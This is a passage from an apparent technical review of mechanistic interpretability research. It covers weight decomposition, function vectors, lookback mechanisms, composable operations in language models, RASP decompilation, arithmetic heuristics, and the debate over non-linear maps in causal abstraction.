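Here $s_c$ is the strength of feature $c$, and the bracketed condition equals 1 when the feature is active and 0 otherwise. Training brings $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ close to the matrix's output $W\mathbf{h}$. Cao and colleagues left out VPD's removal tests and its requirement that the subcomponents add up to the original weights, because adding these losses to similar methods gave mixed or worse results.

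They decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 subcomponents and looked for the circuit that completes the Mary and John sentence. In an early head, they found a subcomponent that responds to repeated names. In another, they found a query subcomponent for names and a key subcomponent for tokens that follow names. The outputs of both heads feed into a later head that signals which name is repeated. Removing one query-key pair from that later head's weights strongly reduced its attention to the repeated name. This confirms what the pair does inside the head but doesn't measure its effect on the name the model outputs. Some subcomponents were less specific than the task requires, such as one for "token after a name" where the circuit needs "token after John".

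For larger models, they decomposed one matrix at a time. In the first test below, a language model had to pick which of five examples didn't belong to a subcomponent. Random guessing would score 0.20. In the second, they removed the subcomponents that most affected a chosen SAE feature and measured how specific the change was to that feature, relative to removing random subcomponents.

| Model | Test | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
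|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Odd one out | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Odd one out | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B | Odd one out | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| GPT-2 small | Specific edit | 3.1× | 3.0× | 0.9× |
| Gemma-2-2B | Specific edit | 2.7× | 4.3× | 0.5× |
| Qwen-3-8B | Specific edit | 6.7× | 2.5× | 0.9× |

VPD's results on the two larger models are close to chance. Poor tuning may explain some of this, since Cao and colleagues used the same sparsity coefficient for all three models. However, they report that adjusting the penalty automatically didn't change their conclusions. The transcoder in the table imitates a single matrix, and Cao and colleagues show that it is a special case of their method. It often does about as well as ASPD, so much of the gain may come from training on local outputs rather than from the link between weights and features.

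ASPD also lacks the property that made VPD's subcomponents convincing as parts of the weights. The switch in the equation exists only in the decomposition, so subtracting $\mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^\top$ from the real matrix changes the output wherever $\mathbf{v}_c^\top\mathbf{h}$ isn't zero, including on tokens where the switch is off. VPD's training penalizes this side effect. ASPD's edits were fairly specific anyway, but its training doesn't ensure this. So far, researchers have shown the stricter guarantee only on small models, and the methods that scale to billions of parameters lack it.

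An alternative is to train a model whose weights are easier to decompose. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned the model for simple tasks and found small circuits whose neurons often matched recognisable concepts. Sparser weights made the models less capable. Larger models eased this trade-off, but the researchers couldn't keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. As with models trained to have sparse attention, the resulting explanation applies to the new model, and the paper reported only preliminary results on using sparse models to explain existing dense ones.

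## Operations and other learned algorithmic steps

Llama 3.1 8B seems to add 6 and 8 in the same way whether the prompt is "6+8=" or a question about which month is six months after August. Researchers could explain this using the state for 14, the neurons involved, or the addition itself. The addition is an operation, a learned transformation from one internal state to another that researchers identify by what it computes. An addition operation should turn the states for any two numbers into the state for their sum, wherever in the model this happens.

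When a model adds two numbers to get 14, the state for 14 is only the operation's output for that pair, and an experimenter can copy it between prompts without learning how the model computed it. A circuit is the set of parts that carries out the operation, and different parts could do the same job in another layer or model. A trigger is a vector that makes the model perform the operation, as the words "add these" might, but it doesn't determine how the answer depends on the numbers. Researchers can only change activations or weights, so they test an operation by changing its input state and checking its output state.

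### Vectors that trigger a task

Early work studied what triggers a model to perform a task. When a prompt gives a few examples of a task, such as words followed by their opposites, a language model can often continue the pattern. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li et al., 2023) found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. Adding this vector in the middle layers made the model perform the task on prompts without any examples. To some extent, adding two function vectors together triggered a more complex task. A function vector helps explain how the model selects a task, but not how it performs it. The vector for opposites, for example, is the same whether the next word is "fast" or "tall", so later layers still have to find the opposite.

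In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to single steps in long written reasoning. Their main test was the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. They sorted activations from layer 17 of Phi-4, a Microsoft model, into 50 clusters, and a language model labelled each cluster from the surrounding text. One cluster matched the nearest-neighbour rule of always going to the closest unvisited city. For each cluster, they averaged the outputs of 35 attention heads over the cluster's tokens, then added the resulting vector while Phi-4 solved the problem.

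The nearest-neighbour vector raised the share of nearest-neighbour routes by 56%, and a vector for generating routes raised the number of distinct routes by 144%. For each of the six behaviours measured, a vector with a fitting label had the largest effect. However, the effects overlapped a lot. The first distance calculation came 87% sooner with the vector for computing distances, but it also came 76% sooner with the route-generating vector and 74% sooner with the nearest-neighbour vector. Each figure is the largest across several layers and strengths, which makes side effects look large too.

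Lippl and colleagues got a cleaner result with vectors for naming the first or last point of a path, which they extracted from a separate, simpler task. They added one of these vectors just after Phi-4 had written out a route. Each vector made the model mention the matching city more often, but not the city at the other end of the route. They also summed a vector for finding the end of a path and a vector for choosing the higher reward. With this sum added, Llama-3-8B did nearly as well without examples on a task that needed both steps as it normally did with them. The same addition failed in some other models.

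They propose that a step is the right size if a vector can induce it. This rule is practical for steering, but it defines steps by what triggers them. A vector that makes a model check its work more often doesn't show what state the checking starts from or how the result depends on that state.

### Binding and lookbacks

Fetching a stored value is a step with a clearer input and output. If a story gives Bob a beer and Carla a coffee, the model has to represent who has which drink as well as the names and drinks themselves. Researchers call this binding. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, describe it with a tensor product representation:

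$$H = \sum_i \mathbf{f}_i\,\mathbf{r}_i^\top$$

Each filler $\mathbf{f}_i$ is a vector for some content, such as "coffee", and each role $\mathbf{r}_i$ is a vector for that content's place in the structure, such as "Carla's drink". If the roles are perpendicular unit vectors, then $H\mathbf{r}_j = \mathbf{f}_j$, so multiplying $H$ by the role for Carla's drink returns "coffee". This multiplication is called unbinding, and it is an operation in the strict sense because the same calculation retrieves whatever fills the role.

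Zhang and McCoy fitted representations of this form, followed by a linear map, to several networks. In small recurrent networks that copied or reversed number sequences, the fitted version could replace the real state with 99.97% accuracy. In three large language models, the fitted version explained over 60% of the variance in activations for simple sentences. These results are evidence about how the models store bound information, but they don't show that the models retrieve it by unbinding.

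In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied retrieval directly by giving Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories and asking what a character believed a container held. In one example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Their explanation starts with ordering IDs, internal labels that mark each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story.

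In a lookback, the model copies one piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside the information to be fetched, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. When attention matches the pointer with the address, it brings the payload forward. A question about Carla's cup takes two lookbacks:

1. The binding lookback uses the ordering IDs of "Carla" and "cup" as pointers. The matching address is at the token "coffee", and the payload is the label "second drink".
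2. The answer lookback uses "second drink" as its pointer. The matching address is again at "coffee", but the payload is now the word itself.

The test of the answer lookback used a source story that mentioned Carla and her cup first and had new drinks, so its answer was "tea". The activation at the last token was then patched into the original story, one layer at a time. If the activation held the word, the model should answer "tea". If it held the pointer "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer". Patching between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer", and patching after layer 56 produced "tea", so the model seems to fetch the word between layers 52 and 56. The "beer" result is especially convincing because "beer" is wrong for both stories, so copying either story's answer couldn't produce it.

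The model appears to use a third lookback when the story states whether one character can see the other's actions. Patching only the sentence that states this worked up to layer 23, and patching only the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between those layers, neither patch worked alone, but the two together did. This is consistent with the model matching two copies, since changing only one copy would break the match. A search that patches one place at a time would have found nothing in those layers.

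The main experiments used 80 stories that the model already answered correctly, each with only two characters. With so few characters, Prakash and colleagues couldn't determine exactly what the visibility lookback fetches.

### One step in many places

Many circuit studies identify a mechanism by its parts and treat different circuits as different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption with a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and has to predict D. The paper varies only how common the words are in the training data.

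Their search method removed connections between components whenever doing so barely changed the output, and it produced 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits were less specialised by word frequency than their structure suggested. Those for rarer words were larger and contained different connections, but connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency range also helped with words from the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations were also interchangeable between the ranges. Even repeated searches with equally common words returned different circuits, probably because the models have redundant connections and small differences in the data determine which ones the search keeps.

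To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pairing, depending on a cue. The tests distinguished these two mechanisms. In the Pythia models, however, the tests could have missed a specialised advantage of less than about one to three percentage points in accuracy, or differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

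Studying individual parts can also mislead in the opposite direction, since a single attention head can perform several separate functions. *Assign and Add* (2026) describes a small model that adds numbers given either directly or through variables. Its attention queries and keys select the numbers, which requires a different route for each kind of prompt, and a later part of the model then performs the same addition operation in both cases.

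### Comparing steps by their inputs and outputs

Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Latent Assembly*, built a method around this distinction. A read map $R$ turns the activation at a chosen layer and set of token positions into a compact state $z$, such as "first record". A write map $W$ puts such a state into the activation $\mathbf{h}$ of another prompt while leaving unrelated information alone. A candidate operation $O$ should then satisfy

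$$R_{\text{out}}\big(T\,[\,W_{\text{in}}(z;\,\mathbf{h})\,]\big) \approx O(z)$$

where $T$ stands for the model's own layers between the two points. In other words, if we write $z$ into a prompt, let the model run and read the result, we should get $O(z)$. This has to hold for states and prompts that the researchers didn't use to fit $O$. Two steps count as the same operation if one shared $O$ predicts both as well as two separately fitted ones do.

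They first tried this on transformers whose operations they knew, because a compiler had built the weights from written programs. Twelve unlabelled steps each rearranged a sequence by one of six rules, such as reversing it or shifting it by two places. Some of the rules recurred in programs that computed the sequence's length differently. The method correctly classified all 66 pairs of steps as same or different, while a classifier based on shared attention heads got only 33 right. Three of the rules occurred only once, so at most 12 pairs could match, and answering "different" every time would have scored at least 54. The attention-head classifier must therefore have labelled different operations as the same in at least 21 pairs.

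A second family of programs rotated and reflected a square. Chen and colleagues learned each operation from single-step programs, then chained the operations to predict ten unseen two-step programs from all eight starting orientations. All 80 predictions worked when they wrote the resulting intermediate states into the model. Chaining the operations in reverse order failed for all six combinations where order matters and worked for all four where it doesn't.

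Success on these tests doesn't establish native use, which means that the model relies on the state when nobody intervenes. The researchers therefore built pairs of transformers with identical behaviour. Later layers read the intermediate state in one transformer of each pair and read a duplicate instead in the other. Changing the original state changed the output as predicted in 64 of 64 cases in the first transformer and in none of 64 in the second. Both contained the state, so a read map alone couldn't have told them apart. A dormant pathway would be harder to rule out, because it does respond when an experimenter changes it, even though the model doesn't normally use it.

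### Selecting and loading a record

The method's main test on pretrained models used small tables in which each record described a person, with fields such as job and city. Each prompt required the model to give one field of the first or last record. Chen and colleagues proposed two operations for this task. SELECT takes the table and the choice of first or last, and produces a reference to a record. LOAD takes the table, that reference and the requested field, and produces the value.

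To check that the model's states had this structure, they took eight average states from Qwen2.5-14B, one for each combination of two records and four fields, and removed the labels. They specified a two-by-four grid in advance and tried all 840 ways to arrange the states in it, looking for one where each state was close to the sum of a row part and a column part. The best arrangement matched the true labels and left 3.5% of the variation unexplained, compared with 16.5% for the next best.

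Next they copied the state after SELECT between prompts. The source prompt asked for Alice's job, which was "doctor". The receiving prompt had a different table and asked for Bob's city. Its answer should show what the copied state contained:

| What the copied state contains | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the model uses | Bob's city |
| The source prompt's answer | Doctor |
| The record and the requested field | Lawyer, Alice's job in the new table |
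| Only a reference to the record | Lima, Alice's city in the new table |

Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-12B gave the answer expected from a record reference, such as "Lima", every time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 83% of the time. The reference is more than a name, because when two records had the same name, it picked out the right one 91% of the time in Qwen and 96% in Gemma, compared with about 50% for the name alone. LOAD therefore resembles an answer lookback in using a stored reference to fetch content from the current text.

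Chen and colleagues then replaced copied states with states that their fitted operations predicted. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model produced the implied answer. The baseline is for SELECT followed by LOAD.

| Test | Qwen, numbers | Qwen, categories | Gemma, categories | Llama, categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELECT | 100 | 84.6 | 87.9 | 70.8 |
| LOAD | 100 | 85.6 | 93.8 | 92.5 |
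| SELECT, then LOAD | 99.0 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 59.8 |
| Baseline | 94.5 | 67.5 | 17.5 | 0 |

The 99.0% for numbers in Qwen is weak evidence because the baseline was already 94.5%. Gemma's result is much stronger evidence, and Llama's chain was clearly less reliable. LOAD also transferred to new fields in Qwen. It was fitted on birth city, former job, age and weekly hours, and it worked in 75% of trials on current city, 60% on current job and 93% on commute time, while no control exceeded 20%.

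The test for native use in Qwen and Gemma used pairs of prompts that differed in one place and had different answers. Copying only the small subspace that LOAD uses, or the subspaces for two further operations called ADD and COMPARE, switched the answer 89–99% of the time. Copying the rest of the activation instead switched it at most 0.6% of the time. If the models normally carried the information elsewhere in the same activation, this second swap should have worked. Both swaps could miss a normal route through other token positions, so this is good evidence of native use but not conclusive.

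### Joining operations from different tasks

If LOAD, ADD and COMPARE are separate operations, they should combine in a new task. But one operation's output may not have the format that another needs as input. Copying raw activations between them never worked, so Chen and colleagues fitted one map that reads an operation's result and another that writes a value into the next operation's input. They fitted each map on the source task for its operation, without any examples of the combined task. Concurrent work on "hidden APIs" looks for interfaces that several later computations share, while *Latent Assembly* also fits the operations on either side of the interface.

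The hardest task was to fetch a sensor's reading, add a correction and compare the result with a threshold. If the reading is 20, the correction 3 and the threshold 25, the answer is "below". The LOAD–ADD–COMPARE chain was right 81% of the time in both Qwen and Gemma. An oracle that gave COMPARE the model's own target state was right 90% of the time in Qwen and about 81% in Gemma. Qwen scored 100% when it wrote out its reasoning. When the researchers made LOAD fetch another sensor's reading, Qwen's final answer changed to the correct one for that reading in 99% of trials, so the chain was passing on specific values.

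The Qwen chain got every unequal comparison on this task right but only 42% of ties, and even the oracle got only 70% of ties. Errors also accumulated in longer chains, with accuracy on unequal comparisons falling from 99% with two operations to 85% with ten.

Without written reasoning, Qwen answered only 33% of the sensor questions correctly, which is what guessing among "above", "below" and "equal" would give. The chain shows that the operations can exchange values when an outside program carries those values between them. It doesn't explain how Qwen answers these questions in one pass, because Qwen generally can't. In another test, Qwen wrote the correct sequence of operations itself for all 400 questions, but the outside program still placed the inputs and ran each step. The set of operations is also small, and all the tasks have a fixed structure. It is still unknown whether most of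 what a language model does divides this cleanly into separate operations.

### Units that span several layers

In Qwen, LOAD spans layers 34 to 42, so only a multi-layer unit could contain it, such as the regions that Mueller and colleagues proposed. Because a region includes several non-linear steps, it can represent more complex functions than a direction in one layer.

Their example is a region for syntax. Researchers would first find all the components with a large indirect effect on subject-verb agreement, then intervene on them while the model answers questions about a text. If its answers barely changed, the model might be relying on shortcuts, such as memorised word pairs, instead of parsing the sentences.

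The proposal is useful because it tests a region on a different task from the one used to find it. But a drop in question-answering performance would be harder to interpret than no change, since the same heads may also have unrelated functions. The results on redundant circuits suggest that the search might also return a different region each time. Researchers could reduce both problems by specifying what the region should compute, as they do for an operation, and testing whether it does.

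### Recovering a whole program

Researchers can sometimes recover the complete algorithm of a small model. RASP is a programming language whose instructions mirror what transformers can do, such as selecting earlier positions, combining information from them and applying a function at each position. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated trained transformers into RASP programs in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They rewrote the model in terms of tokens and positions, removed lines that made little difference, and replaced learned matrices with simple rules where possible. They counted a program as faithful if it made the same predictions as the model on at least 90% of inputs.

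One four-layer model had learned to find the most frequent character in a string. Its literal translation into a program had 16,201,616 lines, but three were enough after pruning. Those three lines calculate how often each character occurs and use the frequencies to choose the output. Another model had learned to copy strings that contain no repeated characters. In two main steps, its program stores the preceding character at every position, then finds the position whose stored character matches the current one. To continue copying "cat" after "a", it finds the position of "t", where the stored character is "a", and outputs "t".

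Huang and colleagues trained their models on strings shorter than 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 150. The method recovered a program for all eight algorithmic tasks where the models still worked on the longer strings, and for none of the three where they didn't. On formal languages, it succeeded for 9 of the 14 where models generalised and none of the 3 where they didn't. This supports the idea that models generalise when they have learned a short algorithm. However, the method also needs to replace each layer's normalisation, which rescales activations, with a fixed linear map. If this replacement doesn't work, the method can fail even when a simple program exists.

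A RASP program describes a whole task for inputs of any length, while an operation such as LOAD is one step that may recur in many tasks. The complete program is the better explanation where it is available. But the models studied so far have been small, with one task each, and Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple program could describe an entire large language model. They suggest looking for subprograms instead.

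### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

A model may also have no clear algorithmic steps to recover. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of partial rules. Each rule responds to a pattern in the numbers and slightly raises the logits of the answers that fit.

One neuron in Llama3-8B, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and promotes numbers in that range. This helps with 226 − 68. If other neurons promote numbers that end in 8 and numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, then 158 is the only number that all of them promote. Together they would produce the right answer, even though no single neuron performs the subtraction.

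About 200 neurons per layer in the middle and later layers were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type of rule. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the sums to which the rule applied by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other sums. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to the given sum brought accuracy close to zero. This was also true at earlier points in training, so the rules didn't seem to have replaced an older algorithm.

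The removals are the strongest evidence here. The 91% figure is weaker because the researchers defined the rule types after looking at the neurons' activity and required only a 60% overlap for a match.

Feucht and colleagues instead described addition in the same family of models as a computation on circles that represent remainders. The two accounts overlap, since a neuron that responds to sums ending in 8 can count as a heuristic or as one point on the circle of period 10. A few scattered rules about remainders would be heuristics, but a complete set that worked for every pair of numbers would amount to an algorithm, so the dispute is partly about coverage, which researchers can measure. Nikankin and colleagues found that rules sometimes fail to respond to sums they should cover, and that when the model was wrong, its heuristic neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer. They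 also regard the remainder features as only part of the mechanism, alongside rules about ranges and individual inputs.

### Evidence that could decide between them

An algorithm should keep working outside the range of its training examples, so adding longer numbers is an obvious test. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports a model whose representation of remainders improved with training but whose accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits. A good circular representation of remainders is evidently not enough for a general procedure. But a model could fail this test either because it represents the longer numbers poorly or because it can't add them.

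Researchers could separate these abilities by writing accurate states into the model for numbers it rarely adds correctly, then checking whether one fixed rule predicts the result. If it does, the model has an addition operation and its errors come from reading the numbers. If the errors instead follow the boundaries of particular neurons' rules, the heuristic account is better. *Latent Assembly* already tests operations on unseen states, but only within familiar ranges.

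Reuse of the same state across tasks is further evidence against each task having its own unrelated rules. For example, a question about months and a plain sum can share the state for 14. This is weaker evidence about how the model computes 14, because a bag of heuristics could also produce an answer in a shared format.

The answer may also depend on the model. Llama3-8B represents each number up to 1,000 as one token, while a model with a separate token for each digit could more easily learn column addition with a carry variable. A single model may also use more than one method. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) favours heuristics for comparing quantities but does not rule out exact computation in the same model. A similar mix of methods could explain why Qwen's COMPARE is reliable for unequal numbers but poor at ties, although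 an inaccurate write map could produce the same pattern.

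## Why a flexible enough search can find any variable

An inaccurate map between activations and variables can hide a variable that the model uses, but a very flexible map can compute one that the model lacks. Patching through such a map may produce every predicted answer even if the network works in some other way. Distributed alignment search (DAS) limits this risk by allowing only rotations, although even a rotation can find a dormant pathway. Researchers still have reasons to allow more flexible maps, because rotations can't isolate the variables in "onion" representations and non-linear maps improved some scores in a 2025 shared task.

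### A map that does the computing

The algorithm described earlier tells whether two pairs of binary digits are alike by comparing $B_1$ and $B_2$, each of which is 1 if the digits in its pair are equal. Geiger and colleagues also describe a small circuit that solves the same task.

The circuit works differently. Its first internal value, $D_1$, is the same as $B_1$, but nothing later reads it. Its second, $D_2$, is already the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four digits in one step. The output copies $D_2$. An invertible map can still extract both of the algorithm's variables:

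- $B_1 = D_1$, and $B_2$ is 1 if $D_1 = D_2$ and 0 otherwise.
- In the other direction, $D_1 = B_1$, and $D_2$ is 1 if $B_1 = B_2$ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose we patch $B_1$ through this map:

| Run | $D_1$ | $D_2$ | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 0 0 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Not alike |
| Source, 1 0 1 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Not alike |
| Base with the source's $B_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Alike |

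The algorithm predicts "alike" for the last row, and the circuit outputs it. But $D_2$ was 0 in both original runs, so the map must have produced the 1 itself. It did this by comparing $B_1$ with $B_2$, which is the last step of the algorithm. The same happens for every base and source, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%.

A rotation can't achieve this. In this example, patching along a single direction raises $D_2$ to at most ½. If we swap the base and the source, the algorithm again predicts "alike", but the same direction now lowers $D_2$.

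### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a suitable map exists for any algorithm that solves a task and any network that meets five assumptions:

1. It is possible to number the inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This holds for text, because every text is a finite string of tokens.
2. No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
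3. At every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation that leads to it.
4. The network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in layers that follow the algorithm's order, and a spare neuron in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

These are fairly mild assumptions for a language model. Sutter and colleagues also prove that a transformer with random weights meets the second with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail because some models can't output certain tokens, but this seems rare.

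The proof builds the map one layer at a time. It first gives each activation that occurs in ordinary runs a code, a list of numbers as long as the activation. No two codes have the same number in the same position. For example, the base might have the code (3, 3, 3) and the source (8, 8, 8). Any single entry then identifies the whole input, so we can declare that the first entry holds $B_1$ and look up its value in a table.

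Patching the first entry gives the code (8, 3, 3), which no ordinary run produces. This code identifies the input that supplied $B_1$ and the input that supplied everything else, which is enough to work out the algorithm's answer. The map can turn this unused code back into any unused activation, so the proof uses one that makes the network give that answer. There are always enough suitable activations, because activation space is continuous and each answer has uncountably many of them, while the inputs and patches produce only countably many codes.

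In this construction, the network has to solve the task only on runs where the patch changes nothing. When a patch mixes codes from two inputs, the map determines the answer. This helps explain how a network that can't do a task could still score well on patching trials.

The theorem leads to what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in another form, but if they allow every invertible map, the existence of a perfect match is no evidence of which algorithm the network uses.

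### Finding algorithms in untrained networks

A map can exist even if no one can learn it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. For non-linear maps they used RevNets, neural networks whose inputs can be computed exactly from their outputs.

The first task was the digit task with each digit replaced by a list of four numbers. A small MLP with three layers of 16 neurons solved it with over 99% accuracy. With rotations, IIA for the two-variable algorithm dropped substantially in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. With RevNets, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The apparent location of the variables therefore depended on the map. The most complex RevNets also reached over 80% IIA on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

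For one algorithm, which stores the entire first list as a variable, IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map. A RevNet could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but it couldn't get above 55% on 1.28 million training examples. The MLP had kept the information, since none of those inputs shared an activation, but it had moved inputs with the same values of $B_1$ and $B_2$ very close together. In the third layer, the closest such pair was about 45 times closer than the closest pair with different values. In the input, it was about twice as close. A trained network can therefore make some of the theorem's maps very hard to learn.

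In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained each network to use a particular algorithm, so they knew which one was correct. The task was to decide whether a middle pair is equal and at least one of two outer pairs is also equal. One algorithm checks the middle pair together with each outer pair and then combines the two results. The other first checks whether either outer pair is equal. With rotations, the first algorithm got a perfect score on a network trained to use it, and the second scored about 75%. On a network trained to use the second, the first scored about 65%. With RevNets, which are more powerful maps, both algorithms scored close to 100% on either network, so the scores no longer showed which algorithm the network had been trained to use.

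The language model experiments used indirect object identification, and the algorithm's variable was the position of the repeated name. Of the four Pythia models, only the two largest, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. But with RevNets, the algorithm matched all four models perfectly when their weights were still random.

Sutter and colleagues also tested the 410-million-parameter model throughout training. An eight-layer RevNet gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including thousands of steps before the model could do the task. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. Rotations came close only on the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. Training seems to make the variable easier to find, so how complex a map must be to find it may be more informative than the best score any map can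 achieve.

### Why new test examples don't settle it

Except where noted, these IIA scores come from examples that the maps weren't trained on. Success on new examples normally rules out memorisation. Here it shows that the map and the network *together* follow a general rule, but it doesn't show which of them contains the rule.

A network with random weights scrambles its input but usually keeps the information. A RevNet can learn to unscramble it and work out the answer, much as another network could learn the task from the original text, and it will then succeed on new sentences too. The map in the theorem's proof, by contrast, is essentially an enormous lookup table, and nothing guarantees that it would generalise. The experiments are therefore a more practical worry than the theorem, because their misleading maps came from ordinary training.

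Researchers had the same problem with probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the property instead of finding it in the activations. Interventions seemed to solve this because they test whether changing the property changes the network's answer. But when an intervention uses a trained map to make the change, the map might also have learned to compute the property.

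### Keeping the map simple

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. The theorem's construction then fails, and in the experiment with known algorithms, rotations identified the correct algorithm. Geiger and colleagues add that if a linear map can extract some information, later parts of the system can probably extract it easily too.

That is a reason to try linear maps first, but it doesn't prove that networks store everything linearly. A transformer's own layers are non-linear, so they can also use information that no linear map isolates. Sutter and colleagues suggest that linear maps can learn part of the task too, because on indirect object identification the maps' IIA sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy. They find the linear account intuitive for this task but say they can't justify that intuition formally.

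Another option is to allow any map but penalise its complexity. Researchers could plot IIA against the size of the map and prefer algorithms that score well with small maps. This would favour the trained Pythia model over the untrained one, but nobody has established how much accuracy justifies a given amount of complexity. Researchers who worked on probes measured how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, plotted its accuracy against its complexity, and measured how briefly they could describe the probe, but none of these methods ended the debate.

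A small map can also mislead, because it can still perform much of the algorithm's computation. The map for the digit circuit makes one comparison, but the whole algorithm makes only three. In the experiment with three pairs, a RevNet with a single layer and a hidden size of 4 gave nearly perfect scores for one algorithm, while rotations scored close to 50% in the later layers. The network may have stored the variables in a slightly non-linear form, or the RevNet may have supplied a missing step. A map's complexity therefore needs to be compared with the algorithm's, even when the map is small by other standards.

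### Untrained networks and new kinds of input

A more direct check is to train the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network. If both networks score 100%, as the 410-million-parameter Pythia model did before and after training, the score is not evidence of what the model learned. If the map succeeds only on the trained network, it depends on something that training changed.

Comparing trained networks with untrained copies should be routine, but it doesn't show which algorithm a network uses. The networks trained to use one algorithm for the three pairs matched both algorithms under RevNets, and scoring higher than untrained copies wouldn't have shown which match was right. The two smaller Pythia models also scored lower after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the models' activations became concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes information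 harder for a map to recover. A difference between trained and untrained networks can therefore reflect how the activations are distributed instead of the variable researchers are looking for.

Testing on new kinds of input is more demanding than testing on new examples of the same kind. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, no map worked on the untrained model. On the fully trained model, RevNets still scored perfectly and rotations did reasonably well. This is good evidence that the maps for the untrained model depended on particular names.

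Researchers have to choose carefully how the test inputs differ from the training inputs. In the number-list task, every test example contained new random numbers, yet RevNets still exceeded 80% on untrained networks. Changing the names exposed one kind of shortcut, but a map that had learned a more general rule could pass the same test. A map can also fail the test even when the model uses the variable, because the model may represent it on the new inputs in a form the map wasn't trained to decode.

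Geiger and colleagues consider generalisation the main reason to look for an algorithm. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by judging each pair separately, we would expect the child to succeed with arrows too. Geiger and colleagues cite a similar result for language models from Jing Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps. In that study, locating causal variables helped predict whether a model would correctly answer changed versions of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the currency changes. If a map did the computing itself, there would be little reason to expect it to predict the model's unpatched answers.

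### Making the allowed interventions part of the claim

Philosophers faced a similar problem before neural networks became common. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose definition of implementation, almost any physical system implements almost any computation, because we can always match its states to the program's. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations. Geiger and colleagues see the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because its maps also satisfy causal conditions.

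They respond by defining what it means for a network to implement an algorithm relative to a class of allowed maps, such as rotations. Each map determines which interventions count as setting a variable. To set $B_1$ in the digit circuit, an experimenter has to fix $D_1$ and also change what $D_2$ computes, so that it depends only on the second pair. This is a much larger change than overwriting one value, and a reader should know about it before accepting that the circuit "has" the variable.

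Geiger and colleagues even accept unrestricted maps as a minimal definition of implementation, because such maps give an experimenter complete control in principle. But they think a good explanation should also predict what the system will do on new inputs or after more training. Two studies can therefore disagree and both be right, if their claims are about different classes of map. Geiger and colleagues don't settle which class to use, and they expect the answer to vary between systems and tasks.

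*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three partial safeguards against contrived maps. Researchers can give each variable a separate group of low-level parts, penalise maps that ignore a real causal influence, and change several variables at once to test how they interact. The first safeguard would reject the digit circuit if researchers applied it directly to $D_1$ and $D_2$, because neither holds $B_2$. It wouldn't reject the circuit if they applied it after the map has rewritten the values, because $B_1$ and $B_2$ are then separate. Changing both variables at once wouldn't reject it either, since the output still follows the algorithm. But applying the first safeguard only to a network's own neurons would also rule out the rotations that trained networks often need.

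### Several explanations without a flexible map

Limiting the map doesn't guarantee a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* trained MLPs small enough to check every candidate. Its map was just a choice of neurons and of which activations count as 0 or 1, with no RevNet. One MLP had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The paper tested only two algorithms on it, and each reached an IIA of 100% at several different sets of neurons.

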